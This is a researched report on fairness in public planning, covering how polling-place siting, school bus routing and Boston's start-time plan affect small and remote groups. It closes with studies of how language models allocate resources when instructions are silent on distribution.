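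To check for bias, the researchers compared each group's share of the voters before and after the losses, and concluded that no group was over- or underrepresented. The American Indian share went from 0.7% to 0.6%. That could mean the group lost about a seventh of its share, though the change is tiny next to the 64% of voters who are white. Like an average over everyone, this check can miss a large loss in a small group. If the missing voters tend to live on remote roads that mapping software handles badly, which seems plausible, the true average trip for American Indian voters is longer than 1.97 miles.

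In their study of turnout in Pennsylvania and Georgia, Bagwe and colleagues excluded anyone who appeared to live more than ten miles from their polling place, because such distances often come from mapping errors. All their exclusions for likely errors came to only 2% or 3% of voters. The ten-mile rule was sensible for estimating an average effect, but in an audit it would remove everyone in the hamlet. An auditor could instead check the long trips by hand, starting with places where many neighbors have the same trip.

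### Redesigned polling places

The Florida and North Carolina study also used a program to choose new sites from among schools, libraries and the existing polling places. One version grouped voters by race and used the fair k-median rule, which minimizes the average distance for the worst-placed group. Because the voter rolls were too large to process in full, the program worked from small weighted samples that closely reproduce the average distances in the full data. It drew a separate sample for each racial group, so a small group couldn't be left out at this step. Another version minimized the longest trip, as the p-center model does.

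| North Carolina, miles | Actual sites | Fair k-median | Longest trip minimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian voters, mean | 1.97 | 1.65 | 2.46 |
| White voters, mean | 1.69 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| Black voters, mean | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.55 |
| Asian voters, mean | 1.23 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| Longest trip by any voter | 40.7 | 13.7 | 12.4 |

The plan that minimized the longest trip made it 1.3 miles shorter than the fair k-median plan did. But American Indian voters' average trip was 0.8 miles longer than under the fair k-median plan, and half a mile longer than their existing average. Minimizing the longest individual trip can therefore leave the worst-placed group worse off.

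American Indian voters still had the longest average trip under the fair k-median plan, probably in part because few suitable buildings were near them. When the program could put a polling place at any voter's home, the group's average fell to 1.31 miles.

In Glades County, Florida, the fair k-median plan reduced the gap between the groups with the longest and shortest median trips from 6.26 miles to 1.21 miles. The plans could still crowd some sites. Limiting each site to 1.5 times the average number of voters required 690 extra sites in Florida and 432 in North Carolina.

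These results don't isolate the effect of the fairness rule, because they mainly compare real sites with optimized ones. Real polling places serve fixed precincts, while the program ignored precinct lines and could assign a voter to any site in its plan. All four groups in the table gained under the fair k-median plan, so much of the improvement may have come from ignoring precinct lines. Isolating the rule's effect would require an ordinary p-median plan for the same voters, buildings and number of sites, which the Gwinnett County runs also lacked. The researchers did compare the two rules on a sample of 4,000 white voters, 1,000 Black voters and no American Indian voters, but only to test their sampling method.

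### Why a turnout planner might neglect remote voters

A planner could count votes instead of measuring distance, which would avoid arguments about how to adjust distance. Bagwe and colleagues estimated how distance to the polling place affects turnout by comparing neighbors on opposite sides of a precinct boundary, who are similar in most ways but vote in different buildings. In the 2018 general election, each extra mile reduced the chance of voting in person by 2.8 percentage points in Pennsylvania and 1.4 in Georgia.

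The larger effect close to the polls was clearest in Pennsylvania. An extra mile there led to a drop of 7.7 points among the closest quarter of voters, who lived 0.4 miles away on average. Among the farthest quarter, at 1.7 miles, the drop was 0.9 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. In Georgia, the drops were 2.8 points for the closest quarter and 1.2 for the farthest.

Suppose a planner could move a Pennsylvania polling place one mile farther from some nearby voters and one mile closer to some remote ones. For every 100 people in each group, the move would lose 7.7 in-person votes among the nearby voters and gain 0.9 among the remote ones. A planner maximizing in-person turnout would make the move only if the remote voters outnumbered the nearby ones by more than 8.5 to 1. With Georgia's figures, the ratio is about 2.4 to 1.

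A maximizer can defend this result as protecting the people who would lose the most time. People who live near the polls are more likely to walk, and an extra mile takes about 20 minutes on foot but only two or three by car. When Bagwe and colleagues measured trips in minutes, assuming that everyone within a mile walks and everyone else drives, they found no strong evidence that the effect varied with distance. But a remote voter without a car would lose far more time, since walking 20 miles takes nearly seven hours, and the estimate for remote voters averages that person with neighbors who drive.

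Counting votes also leaves out the burden on people who drive 20 miles and vote anyway. It leaves out people who gave up voting years ago because of the distance, too, since one more mile won't change what they do. A planner who sees only how people respond to small changes in distance could conclude that remote voters don't mind the trip.

In Pennsylvania, Bagwe and colleagues calculated that using the best existing building in every precinct would raise turnout by 5 percentage points statewide. Their planner chose a site for each precinct separately, so a remote precinct couldn't lose its polling place to a crowded one. A county that used the same estimates to decide which precincts to merge would lack that protection. Bagwe and colleagues didn't do this calculation for Georgia. Anyone there could vote by mail without giving a reason, and people who lived farther from their polling place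 did so more often. Distance had no clear effect on total turnout in Georgia, so a planner who cared only about turnout would have little reason to shorten anyone's trip.

### A hamlet inside a larger category

Under the fair k-median rule, the hamlet lost its site when the county combined it with East into one district. Grouping people into broad categories can have the same effect. Suppose the county uses two ethnic categories. The larger has 6,000 members, with 3,500 in West, 2,200 in East and all 300 hamlet residents. The smaller has 4,000, with 2,500 in West and 1,500 in East.

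| Sites in | Larger category, mean trip | Smaller category, mean trip | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and East | 1.0 mile | 0 miles | 1.0 mile |
| West and the hamlet | 1.1 miles | 1.125 miles | 1.125 miles |
| East and the hamlet | 1.75 miles | 1.875 miles | 1.875 miles |

The rule selects West and East because 1.0 is the lowest figure in the last column. An auditor using the same two categories would report that the plan treats the worse-placed group as well as possible, even though 300 of that group's members travel 20 miles.

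North Carolina's "American Indian" category could hide differences of this kind. Most of the Lumbee live in the southeast of the state, while the Eastern Band of Cherokee's land is in the mountains near the western border. An average of 1.97 miles for the whole category doesn't show whether one tribe's members travel much farther than the other's.

Software that counties already use raises the same issue. The Center for Inclusive Democracy's *Voting Location Siting Tool*, available to election officials in 14 states, suggests half-mile-wide areas where a polling place would serve voters well. Its data include race or ethnicity, disability, poverty, turnout and voting by mail, and officials can customize the model for local needs. A hamlet whose residents don't stand out on any of these measures would depend on an official who knows about it to take it into account.

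An audit can avoid the problem by sorting people by the length of their trips and seeing who travels farthest. The Florida and North Carolina researchers did this for the 10% of voters with the longest trips. In North Carolina, white voters made up 76% of that tenth, compared with 64% of all voters in the data. But a tenth can be too many people. In the county it would be 1,000 residents, 700 of whom travel no distance under the West and East plan, so the median trip of the "worst-placed" tenth would be 0 miles. An auditor should therefore start with the longest trip and work down.

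### Overlapping groups

A plan can treat every category equally and still fail people who belong to two of them. Suppose a town has 100 voters of each of these four kinds, with these trips to the polls:

| | Has a car | No car |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 3 miles | 1 mile |
| 65 or over | 1 mile | 3 miles |

Younger and older voters both average 2 miles to their polling place, as do people with and without cars. An audit by age alone or car ownership alone would find nothing wrong, although older people without cars have a 3-mile trip that many of them can't make. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses "marginal fairness" to mean equal treatment of whole categories, and "intersectional fairness" to mean equal treatment of every combination of categories, such as white women over 60.

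Checking every combination of characteristics produces very small groups. Eight racial categories, two sexes, four age bands, and yes-or-no entries for disability and car ownership make 256 combinations. A county of 10,000 people would average 39 people per combination, and many combinations would have only a few members or none.

### Six long waits among thirty voters

An audit of results, such as how long people waited, can miss a disparity that affects a small group. Suppose 10% of a county's voters wait more than 30 minutes. Among 30 voters who use wheelchairs, an auditor would expect 3 long waits but finds 6. Even if wheelchair users faced the same odds as everyone else, 6 or more of them would have a long wait about 7% of the time. Auditors often require a probability below 5% before they call a difference significant, so this difference would not qualify. If 60 of 300 wheelchair users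 had long waits, the rate would still be 20%, but the probability would be less than one in a million.

The 5% standard also misses many real problems. Suppose wheelchair users face double the usual risk. With 30 records, the auditor needs at least 7 long waits to meet the standard, and would find that many only 39% of the time. Records from four similar elections would raise the figure to about 90%, but the polling place could stay inaccessible for years while the auditor collected them. These calculations assume that each wait is independent, but people in the same line tend to wait about equally long, which weakens the evidence further.

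Testing many groups makes this worse. If an auditor tested all 256 combinations at the 5% level, up to 13 could look unfair by chance. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but a group of 30 would then need 11 long waits to be flagged, nearly four times the expected number.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes how to calculate the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size. In a tiny group, the test may not detect even the largest possible disparity. For example, if half of all voters have long waits, a group of four voters who all have long waits would not differ significantly at the 5% level, because that would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

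*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a disparity that chance can't plausibly explain. The score is zero whenever the range of plausible values for the disparity includes zero. This is useful in training, because a model that tries to correct every random gap becomes less accurate without becoming fairer. But 6 long waits among 30 people could score zero even if the disadvantage is real. An agency that reported only this score could claim to be fair to all of its smallest groups because they are too small to rule out chance.

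### Checking the plan for every person

A siting plan assigns every resident to a site, so an auditor can calculate every trip without drawing a sample, and doesn't need a significance test to establish that the hamlet's residents travel 20 miles. If 30 wheelchair users travel 6 miles on average and everyone else travels 2, that difference is a fact about the plan, however few people it affects. The Florida and North Carolina researchers gave a similar reason for reporting some of their figures without confidence intervals, since their records covered every registered voter. The coverage does have to be complete, though, because a confidence interval accounts for random sampling error but can't correct for voters who are missing because they live on hard-to-map roads.

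An auditor can check other parts of a plan in the same way, including its opening hours, the number of machines per voter and whether each building has a ramp, but can't tell from the plan how long people will wait. For a group of 30, investigating the 6 long waits one by one may be more useful than testing whether 6 is too many. If 4 of the 6 voters had to wait for someone to unlock a side door, the county has found a fault it can fix before the next election.

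### Noisy counts and missing categories

Auditors also need to know where people live and which groups they belong to, and this information is often private. In 2020 the U.S. Census Bureau protected it with differential privacy, which adds random amounts to the published figures. Under this method, as Jacobsen and Kohli explain informally, changing one person's data must not change the likely results by much. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bureau added these random amounts to its counts of detailed racial and ethnic groups.

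The same amount of noise matters far more for a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise has a standard deviation of 20 people. That is 0.3% of West's population and 7% of the hamlet's, but two-thirds of an ethnic group with 30 members. Noise could also change a close decision. The hamlet needs more than 555 residents to get the second site under the p-median model. If it had 540, there would be about a 22% chance that the published count was high enough to win the site.

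In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) set a new policy for the bureau's published statistics. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), it bans added noise and requires the bureau to "coarsen" data instead, or to suppress them if nothing else protects privacy. Coarsening data means publishing less detail, for instance by merging small places or categories into larger ones. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, a former chief scientist at the bureau, said this would "drastically" reduce the level of detail. A department spokesperson said the order was meant to maintain public confidence in the data.

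Coarsening the data is worse than adding noise for a small group that needs a planner to notice it. With noise, a planner might read that the hamlet has 280 people or 320, whereas coarser data might show only an eastern district of 4,000. The complaint behind the ban is still reasonable, since villagers may not trust a census that deliberately publishes the wrong population for their village.

Publishing exact counts for every small group would risk revealing people's identities. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that, in the Census Bureau's tests, more than 52 million people in the 2010 census could be identified by linking its records to commercial data. People who fear exposure may refuse to answer, which leaves them out of every count. The center also reports that the bureau has delayed a new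 category for Middle Eastern and North African people, and that the administration was circulating a proposal in August 2026 to drop race and ethnicity from the main census form. Without those questions, auditors in many states would have much less information for comparing racial groups' access to the polls.

An election office can still plan with the exact addresses on its own voter roll, so the loss of detail mainly affects outsiders who want to check the plan. The Florida and North Carolina researchers kept their address coordinates private to protect voters, which makes their results harder to check. Settlements are easier to audit than groups of people because anyone with a road map can measure how far a hamlet is from its polling place. For wheelchair users or a small ethnic group, the county could let an outside auditor use the exact records in confidence and publish the group's average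 trip if the group is large enough to protect its members' privacy.

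## Can people change a plan once they can read it? Evidence from school bus routing

After an audit finds a group with long trips, somebody still has to change the plan. School buses are a good test of whether people can get a plan changed, because parents notice at once when a bus comes an hour earlier. In December 2017 Boston published new school start times chosen with an optimization model, then withdrew them the same month after parents protested. Whether the withdrawal was a good outcome depends on who would have gained from the plan and who stopped it.

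### What routing models minimize

A routing model decides which stops each bus visits and in what order. Bertsimas and Delarue note in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* that most studies minimize the number of buses. Others minimize miles driven or the total time students spend getting to school.

Suppose a bus leaves a school to collect 20 children from a town 10 minutes away and one child from a farm 20 minutes beyond the town. The bus passes through the town on the way out and on the way back, and it can pick up the town's children either time using the same number of buses and miles. The town's children ride for 50 minutes if they board on the way out and 10 if they board on the way back, while the farm child rides for 30 minutes in both cases. The total is 1,030 student-minutes under the first plan and 230 under the second, a difference that only a model that counts students'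 time would include.

Minimizing students' total travel time also disadvantages the farm child. A one-minute detour adds one student-minute when only that child is aboard and 21 when the bus is full. The plan with the lowest total therefore tends to put detours early in the route, and the child who boards first sits through all of them.

A school district generally has to carry every eligible child, so children who live far away usually have a long ride. A public shuttle may have no such duty, so a remote place can end up with no service.

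### A village the shuttle never reaches

Suppose a shuttle has one 60-minute shift a day and three places it could serve:

| Place | Riders | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Area A | 30 | 25 |
| Area B | 20 | 30 |
| The village | 5 | 35 |

Serving A and B takes 55 minutes and gives 50 people a ride. Serving A and the village takes exactly 60 minutes and gives 35 people a ride. B and the village don't fit. A planner who maximizes riders picks A and B every day, because nothing changes overnight. The village never gets a shuttle, so its losses don't even out over time.

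If the shuttle served A and the village one day in five, it would carry 50 people on four days and 35 on the fifth, an average of 47. Losing three riders a day, or 6%, would take the village from no service to a weekly visit. Other objectives give it more:

| Objective | Days the village gets a shuttle | Average daily riders |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize riders | None | 50 |
| Proportional fairness, applied to each rider's share of days | 1 in 5 | 47 |
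| Minimize the total gap between visits | 1 in 3 | 45 |
| Maximize the service of the worst-served place | 1 in 2 | 42.5 |

The third objective, a simple version of minimizing total waiting, adds up every rider's average number of days between visits. If the village is served one day in three, B's 20 riders have an average gap of 1.5 days and the village's five have a gap of 3, for a total of 45. Serving the village one day in five gives 50, and never serving it makes the total infinite. An objective based on waiting can therefore protect a small place without a fairness term, as long as the total includes people who have no service.

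Someone who wants to maximize total welfare could also support the weekly visit. On that day, 20 people in B lose a ride and five villagers gain one, so total welfare rises if a villager's only ride of the week is worth more than four times as much as a B resident's fifth ride. That seems plausible for grocery shopping but not for commuting.

### Long rides in rural New England

Even an objective based on total time can help remote riders when the existing routes are bad enough. Hegde and Vaze (2025), in *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling*, redesigned the morning routes of two rural districts that had planned them by hand. Their model keeps the number of buses fixed and solves

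$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_s \big[(d_s - p_s) + (\Lambda - d_s) + w_s\big] \qquad \text{subject to} \quad d_s - p_s \le T \ \text{for every student } s$$

where $p_s$ is the time the bus picks up student $s$, $d_s$ is the time it drops them off, $\Lambda$ is when school starts, $w_s$ is the walk to the stop and $T$ is the longest ride allowed. The three terms are the ride, the wait at school and the walk. The drop-off times cancel, so the best plan makes pick-ups as late as possible after allowing for the walks.

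The average commute fell from 33.6 to 26.2 minutes in one district and from 41.8 to 31.5 minutes in the other. Long commutes often fell most. Among the second district's middle school students, the median dropped from 37 to 27 minutes, and the 95th percentile, which only one student in twenty exceeds, dropped from 76 to 46. One of the main reasons was that the district cut its stops from 208 to 154, which helped the students who had been sitting through most of them. The average walk grew by about a minute.

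Between 26% and 32% of students got a longer commute. Students who board near the end of a route were the most likely to be affected, and their commutes usually grew by less than five minutes. Some children still had very long trips after the redesign. In the second district, the 95th percentile for elementary students was 63 minutes.

These results compare an optimized plan with a handmade one, so they can't show how remote students would fare under a different objective. Hegde and Vaze also group students by school and by length of commute, so a longer ride for three children in one hamlet wouldn't show up.

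### Fifty fewer buses in Boston

Boston also drew its routes by hand. It spent $120 million on school buses in 2016, more than a tenth of its school budget, according to The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*. In 2017 the district held a contest to find a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won.

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains how the winning algorithm works. The algorithm first assigns each school's students to as few stops as possible within walking limits. It then generates several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, and picks one set per school so that the whole district needs as few buses as possible. The cheapest routes for one school can be wasteful for the district, because a bus on a long route may finish too late to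 serve a second school.

The algorithm's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the handmade ones. The district cut only 50 buses in the first year, which saved about $5 million, and the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* reports that the algorithm also kept every ride to an hour or less. Boston was still using the algorithm two years later.

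### A new timetable for 125 schools

Start times affect how many buses a district needs. Banerjee and Smilowitz (2018), in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem*, give the example of two schools with two routes each. If both schools start at the same time, the district needs four buses. If one starts 45 minutes earlier, two buses can serve both.

Boston's schools had started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 since 1990. The 1990 policy required schools to rotate among these start times every five years, much as the shuttle could rotate between B and the village. But the district never enforced the rotation, and most schools kept their original time. By 2017, elementary schools in wealthier neighborhoods started later, and the correlation between household income and start time was 0.78. Route Fifty reports that 10% of white students started before 8:00, compared with 30%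 of Black students.

The MIT team built a second model to choose new start times. After a public consultation, the district settled on four main goals: more high school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary students finishing after 4:00, better times for schools with many special education students, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms. It also wanted the plan to be equitable. The model could combine all of these in one objective, with weights that the district chose. In an appendix, the team suggests an equity penalty equal to the squared difference between two groups' average dissatisfaction with their start times. This penalty is zero if both groups are equally unhappy, so on its own it has the same levelling-down problem as the Gini coefficient.

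Administrators had also considered the goal of keeping overall change small, but ranked it below the others. The model could have included it as a penalty for moving a school from its current start time.

The plan did well on the goals the district chose. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Estimates of the yearly savings range from $12 million to $18 million. On 6 December 2017, the School Committee unanimously adopted a policy requiring future start times to optimize these goals.

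### Sixteen days of protest

Families then looked up their own schools. About 84% of the city's 125 public schools would get a new start time, and some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), start times at 17 elementary schools would shift by two hours or more.

The district had consulted families and staff about the project. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the committee three weeks before the vote, reported survey responses from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, along with 17 public events. But the survey asked people which times they liked, and most of the discussion was about goals, so people agreed to an objective without seeing how it would affect them. The law professor Ellen Goodman argues in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic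 Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that the consultation didn't make clear how students' schedules would change, and that families couldn't try out the model themselves.

An online petition gathered more than 8,000 signatures, and about 80 people testified against the schedule. Parents of young children objected to the early mornings and the cost of longer after-school care. Some families would have had three bus schedules to manage. Michelle Wu, the president of the City Council, proposed that no school should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, which would have added a guarantee to the model. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later account of the project, gives the median change as one hour. Her limit could therefore have ruled out the new times for as many as half of the schools that were moving.

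On 15 December the district said it would reconsider. A week later the superintendent, Tommy Chang, cancelled the new times for the coming school year. He wrote in a letter, which appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the changes would have disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

### Who would have gained

Parents generally preferred a start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, 39% of white students started then, and they were the only major racial group for whom it was the most common slot. The plan would have raised the share to about 54% in each major group.

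But these figures combine all grades, and the plan moved start times for older and younger students in opposite directions, so gains for teenagers hid the effect on elementary students. The Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organizations looked at elementary students separately. Their statement, Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, said the plan would give more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian ones, start times before 8:00 or after 9:00.

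The three organizations also argued that the same change would hurt some families more than others. Parents of color were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, and an elementary school that starts at 7:15 may finish before 2:00. After-school care for two children at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. The district's analysis had found that the changes didn't vary by race or income, but that only shows that the groups would have an equal number of disrupted mornings. The parents' group QUEST responded to the analysis in *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times*, which asked whether sharing hardship equally makes a plan good.

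### Limiting how far any school has to move

Banerjee and Smilowitz built a scheduling model that does account for disruption. They measure the burden on a school by how many minutes its start time moves, and compare two ways of reducing it. One minimizes the total change across all schools, and the other, leximin, starts by minimizing the largest change.

They tested both on ten simulated districts modeled on a real one, each with 15 schools that all start at 8:45:

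| Buses available | Objective | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum (23 or 24) | Smallest total change | 19.8 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| The minimum (23 or 24) | Leximin | 21.1 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| Eight more | Smallest total change | 10.8 minutes | 12.2 minutes |
| Eight more | Leximin | 13.2 minutes | 7.1 minutes |

Compared with minimizing the total change, leximin raised the average change by about 7% with the fewest buses and made the changes only slightly more equal, because nearly every schedule that needs so few buses has to spread out the schools' start times. With eight more buses, leximin raised the average by 22% but made the changes much more equal. Minimizing the total left more schools at their current times but moved some by 30 or 35 minutes.

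If all the schools in a district start at the same time, limiting how far start times can move can give up little of the savings. In these simulations, such a district could save more than $750,000 a year without changing any school's start time by more than 15 minutes. When start times were already spread out, as they were in Boston, small changes saved much less.

The model helps small groups because leximin gives a school with 50 students the same protection as one with 1,000. But like the polling model that counted only extra miles, it protects the current arrangement, even if a school has had a bad 7:30 start time since 1990. A district can set the model to penalize keeping a bad start time, and Boston would have needed to use that option.

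### Two readings of the withdrawal

One reading of the Boston case is that public challenge worked. The plan would have imposed a serious burden that its objective didn't include, families noticed as soon as they could see what it meant for their own schools, and the district stopped the plan before it harmed anyone. The civil rights groups' opposition makes it hard to dismiss the protest as privileged parents defending their own schedules.

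The other reading is that well-organized families blocked a plan that would have helped students who had worse start times. Members of the MIT team noticed that most critics at a School Committee meeting came from wealthier areas. Schools with more disadvantaged students also had lower response rates in the district's survey, so their families may have been underrepresented from the start. After the plan was withdrawn, most high school students still started school before 8:00. The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the decision but pointed out that it would be hard on schools that started at 9:30 and finished after 4:10.

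The first reading seems right about the objections and the second about the result. The civil rights groups never asked the district to abandon later high school starts. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, two of them repeated their support for the change, though they wanted less disruption to after-school activities. The district still cancelled all the schedule changes. It might have struggled to keep only the popular half, because high schools and elementary schools share buses, and moving only one group could have been expensive. But it could have rerun the model with Wu's one-hour limit and published the cost.

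Neither reading is very encouraging for a small group. Boston's parents had thousands of signatures and the support of five city councilors, while the village has five riders. If objections succeed when people find a real fault, a small group can win too, provided someone has to answer its objection. If objections succeed mostly for the well organized, the right to object can even hurt a small group that would gain from a change. Suppose the shuttle's operator proposed serving the village one day in five. B's 20 riders would each lose a day, and they would outnumber the villagers four to one at the public meeting. A guaranteed weekly visit would protect the village better than another consultation. It would also help if reviewers considered who loses under the current timetable, as they would for any other plan, instead of treating it as the safe choice when people disagree.

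### What other districts could show

San Francisco took a different approach with two of the same researchers, Delarue and Martin. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the two researchers gave the district a spreadsheet in which policymakers could tick the conditions they wanted and get a new schedule in under a minute. The district chose new times by April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. In a survey a year later, a majority of elementary school parents and staff approved.

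This is weak evidence that the spreadsheet made the difference. A California law required later starts, so the schools couldn't keep the old timetable, and they were about to reopen after a year of online classes. The public's role is also unclear. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) includes parents and principals among those who explored the trade-offs, whereas the business school describes tools for policymakers. Majority approval also doesn't show how the smallest schools fared.

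Asking families to set the weights doesn't fix unequal influence either. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes a model that takes weights from a survey. The team acknowledges doing little to explore how those weights might affect the results. If response rates differed as they did in Boston, the weights would mostly reflect the families who answered.

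Districts that revised a plan after protests, instead of dropping it, could provide better evidence. For each school, researchers would need to record its size, its families' incomes, the change the district first proposed, the number of objections and the final start time. If challenging a plan works as supporters hope, a small, poor school facing a two-hour shift should win relief as often as a large, wealthy one facing the same shift. If organization matters more, schools with wealthier families and more objections should win relief more often. Researchers should also check whether the students who stood to gain from the first plan still gained from the revised one, since those students may never have attended a meeting.

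## What AI planners do when the instruction is silent about distribution

Boston's school district argued over its goals before a model optimized for them, but a county office that gives the job to an AI model may type only one sentence, such as "put our two sites where they minimize average travel time". That sentence doesn't limit how far anyone has to travel, so how the hamlet fares depends on how the model handles the omission.

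An AI planner can pick the recipients itself, by reading the county's figures and answering "West and East", or it can turn the request into an optimization model, written as code, and let a solver choose. The second method is easier to audit because anyone who reads the code can see whether it limits trip length. If the planner picks directly, an auditor has only its answer and its explanation, and the explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

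If everyone travels at the same speed, minimizing average time also minimizes average distance, so a planner that follows the instruction exactly will choose West and East in either case. This is a specification problem because the instruction left out something the county may care about. It would be disobedience if the county had set a 10-mile limit and the planner had ignored it. Training a model to follow instructions more closely would help with disobedience but wouldn't help the hamlet. A human analyst could easily make the same omission, but one AI model may repeat it across hundreds of counties.

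### A mayor with twelve workers

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models play the mayor of a small town who assigns jobs to 12 workers. The workers are smaller language models, and the jobs are math problems and questions that take several steps of research. A worker earns a commission for each job, even if the job fails. The jobs come in 63 sequences of 50, and each sequence groups jobs that suit the same workers, so the mayor always has to choose between high output and equal shares.

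Efficiency is the number of jobs solved divided by the computing cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the job counts. If five of the 12 workers share all the jobs equally and the others get none, fairness is 5/12, or 0.42. The combined score multiplies efficiency by fairness. These are some of the average results:

| Who assigns the jobs | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
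| Rule: whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the workers with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest of the 20 models) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5 (lowest of the 20 models) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

All 20 models scored below the rule that gives each job to whoever has had the fewest, and 15 scored below random choice. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favor output over equality. The models produced a lot of inequality, but they were also poor at maximizing output. The most efficient model reached 69.46, little more than half of what a simple rule achieved. Grok 4 was both less fair and less efficient than the fewest-jobs rule.

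Part of the explanation is that some models relied heavily on workers' initial test scores. The correlation between those scores and the number of jobs a worker received was 0.88 for Grok 4 and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. A planner that relies heavily on early scores could neglect a group because the early data about it was poor, whatever the planner's objective.

Shi and colleagues also limited how much the models could write before each choice. They report that shorter answers made the models less fair and more efficient, but their detailed results support only the drop in fairness. When nine models were limited to a one-sentence explanation, fairness fell in eight, while efficiency rose in five and fell in four. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) reports a related pattern in code generation, where letting models reason first reduced the average rate of socially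 biased code from 0.64 to 0.40.

Social pressure had a clearer effect. Promising the mayor a reward for equal shares, or threatening a penalty for inequality, raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value had less than half the effect. Even under pressure, no model matched the fewest-jobs rule.

The experiment can't show what models do when an instruction is silent about distribution, because the mayor's instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and the experiment reported the Gini coefficient after every job. Equal job counts are also a poor measure of how well a small group is served. The workers have no needs, whereas a clinic that gave every patient the same number of appointments would fail the sickest. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

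### What models treat as fair

The study that comes closest to testing a silent instruction is older still. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide a few items among people who valued them differently. Unless the instruction asked for fairness, the models persistently maximized total value. When it asked for the fairest division, they still rarely chose the most equal one. One problem had a single perfectly equal division. In an earlier study, 32.6% of people chose it, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did.

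This doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because a model that avoids an equal division may be avoiding waste. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's examples, the perfectly equal division gives two people 35 points each and throws an item away. A second division gives them 45 and 65, so both are better off. A third gives them 80 and 40, which is the highest total. Only the choice between the second and third divisions shows how much weight a model gives to the worse-off person.

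The models' choices also depended on how the researchers posed the problem. When GPT-4o was given a list of possible divisions, it picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem. Models that had to produce a division often gave each item to whoever valued it most, which tends to raise the total value. A planner could therefore ignore the hamlet when drawing up a plan but favor it when comparing two finished plans.

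More recent tests cover different tasks. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) included GPT-5.6-Terra, but they asked each model whether a share given to itself was acceptable. The models applied stricter standards than people did. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching human participant 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model. Judging one's own share is a different task from planning for other people, so these results are weak evidence of how a model would plan for the hamlet.

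Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) address small groups more directly in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*. They gave 11 models 208 invented cases about patients with rare diseases, each with two defensible choices that served different ethical values. Every model chose justice more often than any other value, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. But the models most often chose justice as equal distribution of resources, and less often as priority for the greatest need. In this study, equal distribution meant questioning whether an expensive therapy should take a disproportionate share of the budget.

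A model that favors fairness in this sense could be worse for a small group than one that maximizes total benefit. It might refuse the hamlet a site because $2,000 per resident is far more than the county spends on anyone else. However, GPT-4.1 drafted the cases, and nearly all the justice cases put a committee in charge, so the preference may partly reflect how the researchers built the test.

### When the model writes the objective

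An AI model writing code for a solver can add a rule about distribution, leave one out, or ask whether the county wants one. Apparently no published study has tested which it does when the request doesn't mention distribution, though several have tested related skills.

In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI models ask for missing information before they write an optimization model. They started with 100 complete problems and removed some of the facts, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point. A simulated user knew the missing facts but revealed them only when asked. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered all the important facts in 58% of runs. The models often assumed an answer without checking.

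Ge and colleagues improved on this by having a model keep a list of unresolved questions. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and multiple-choice questions, the share of runs that recovered every important fact rose from 51% to 68%. The number of questions also rose from 2.4 to 10 per run, which could frustrate an official.

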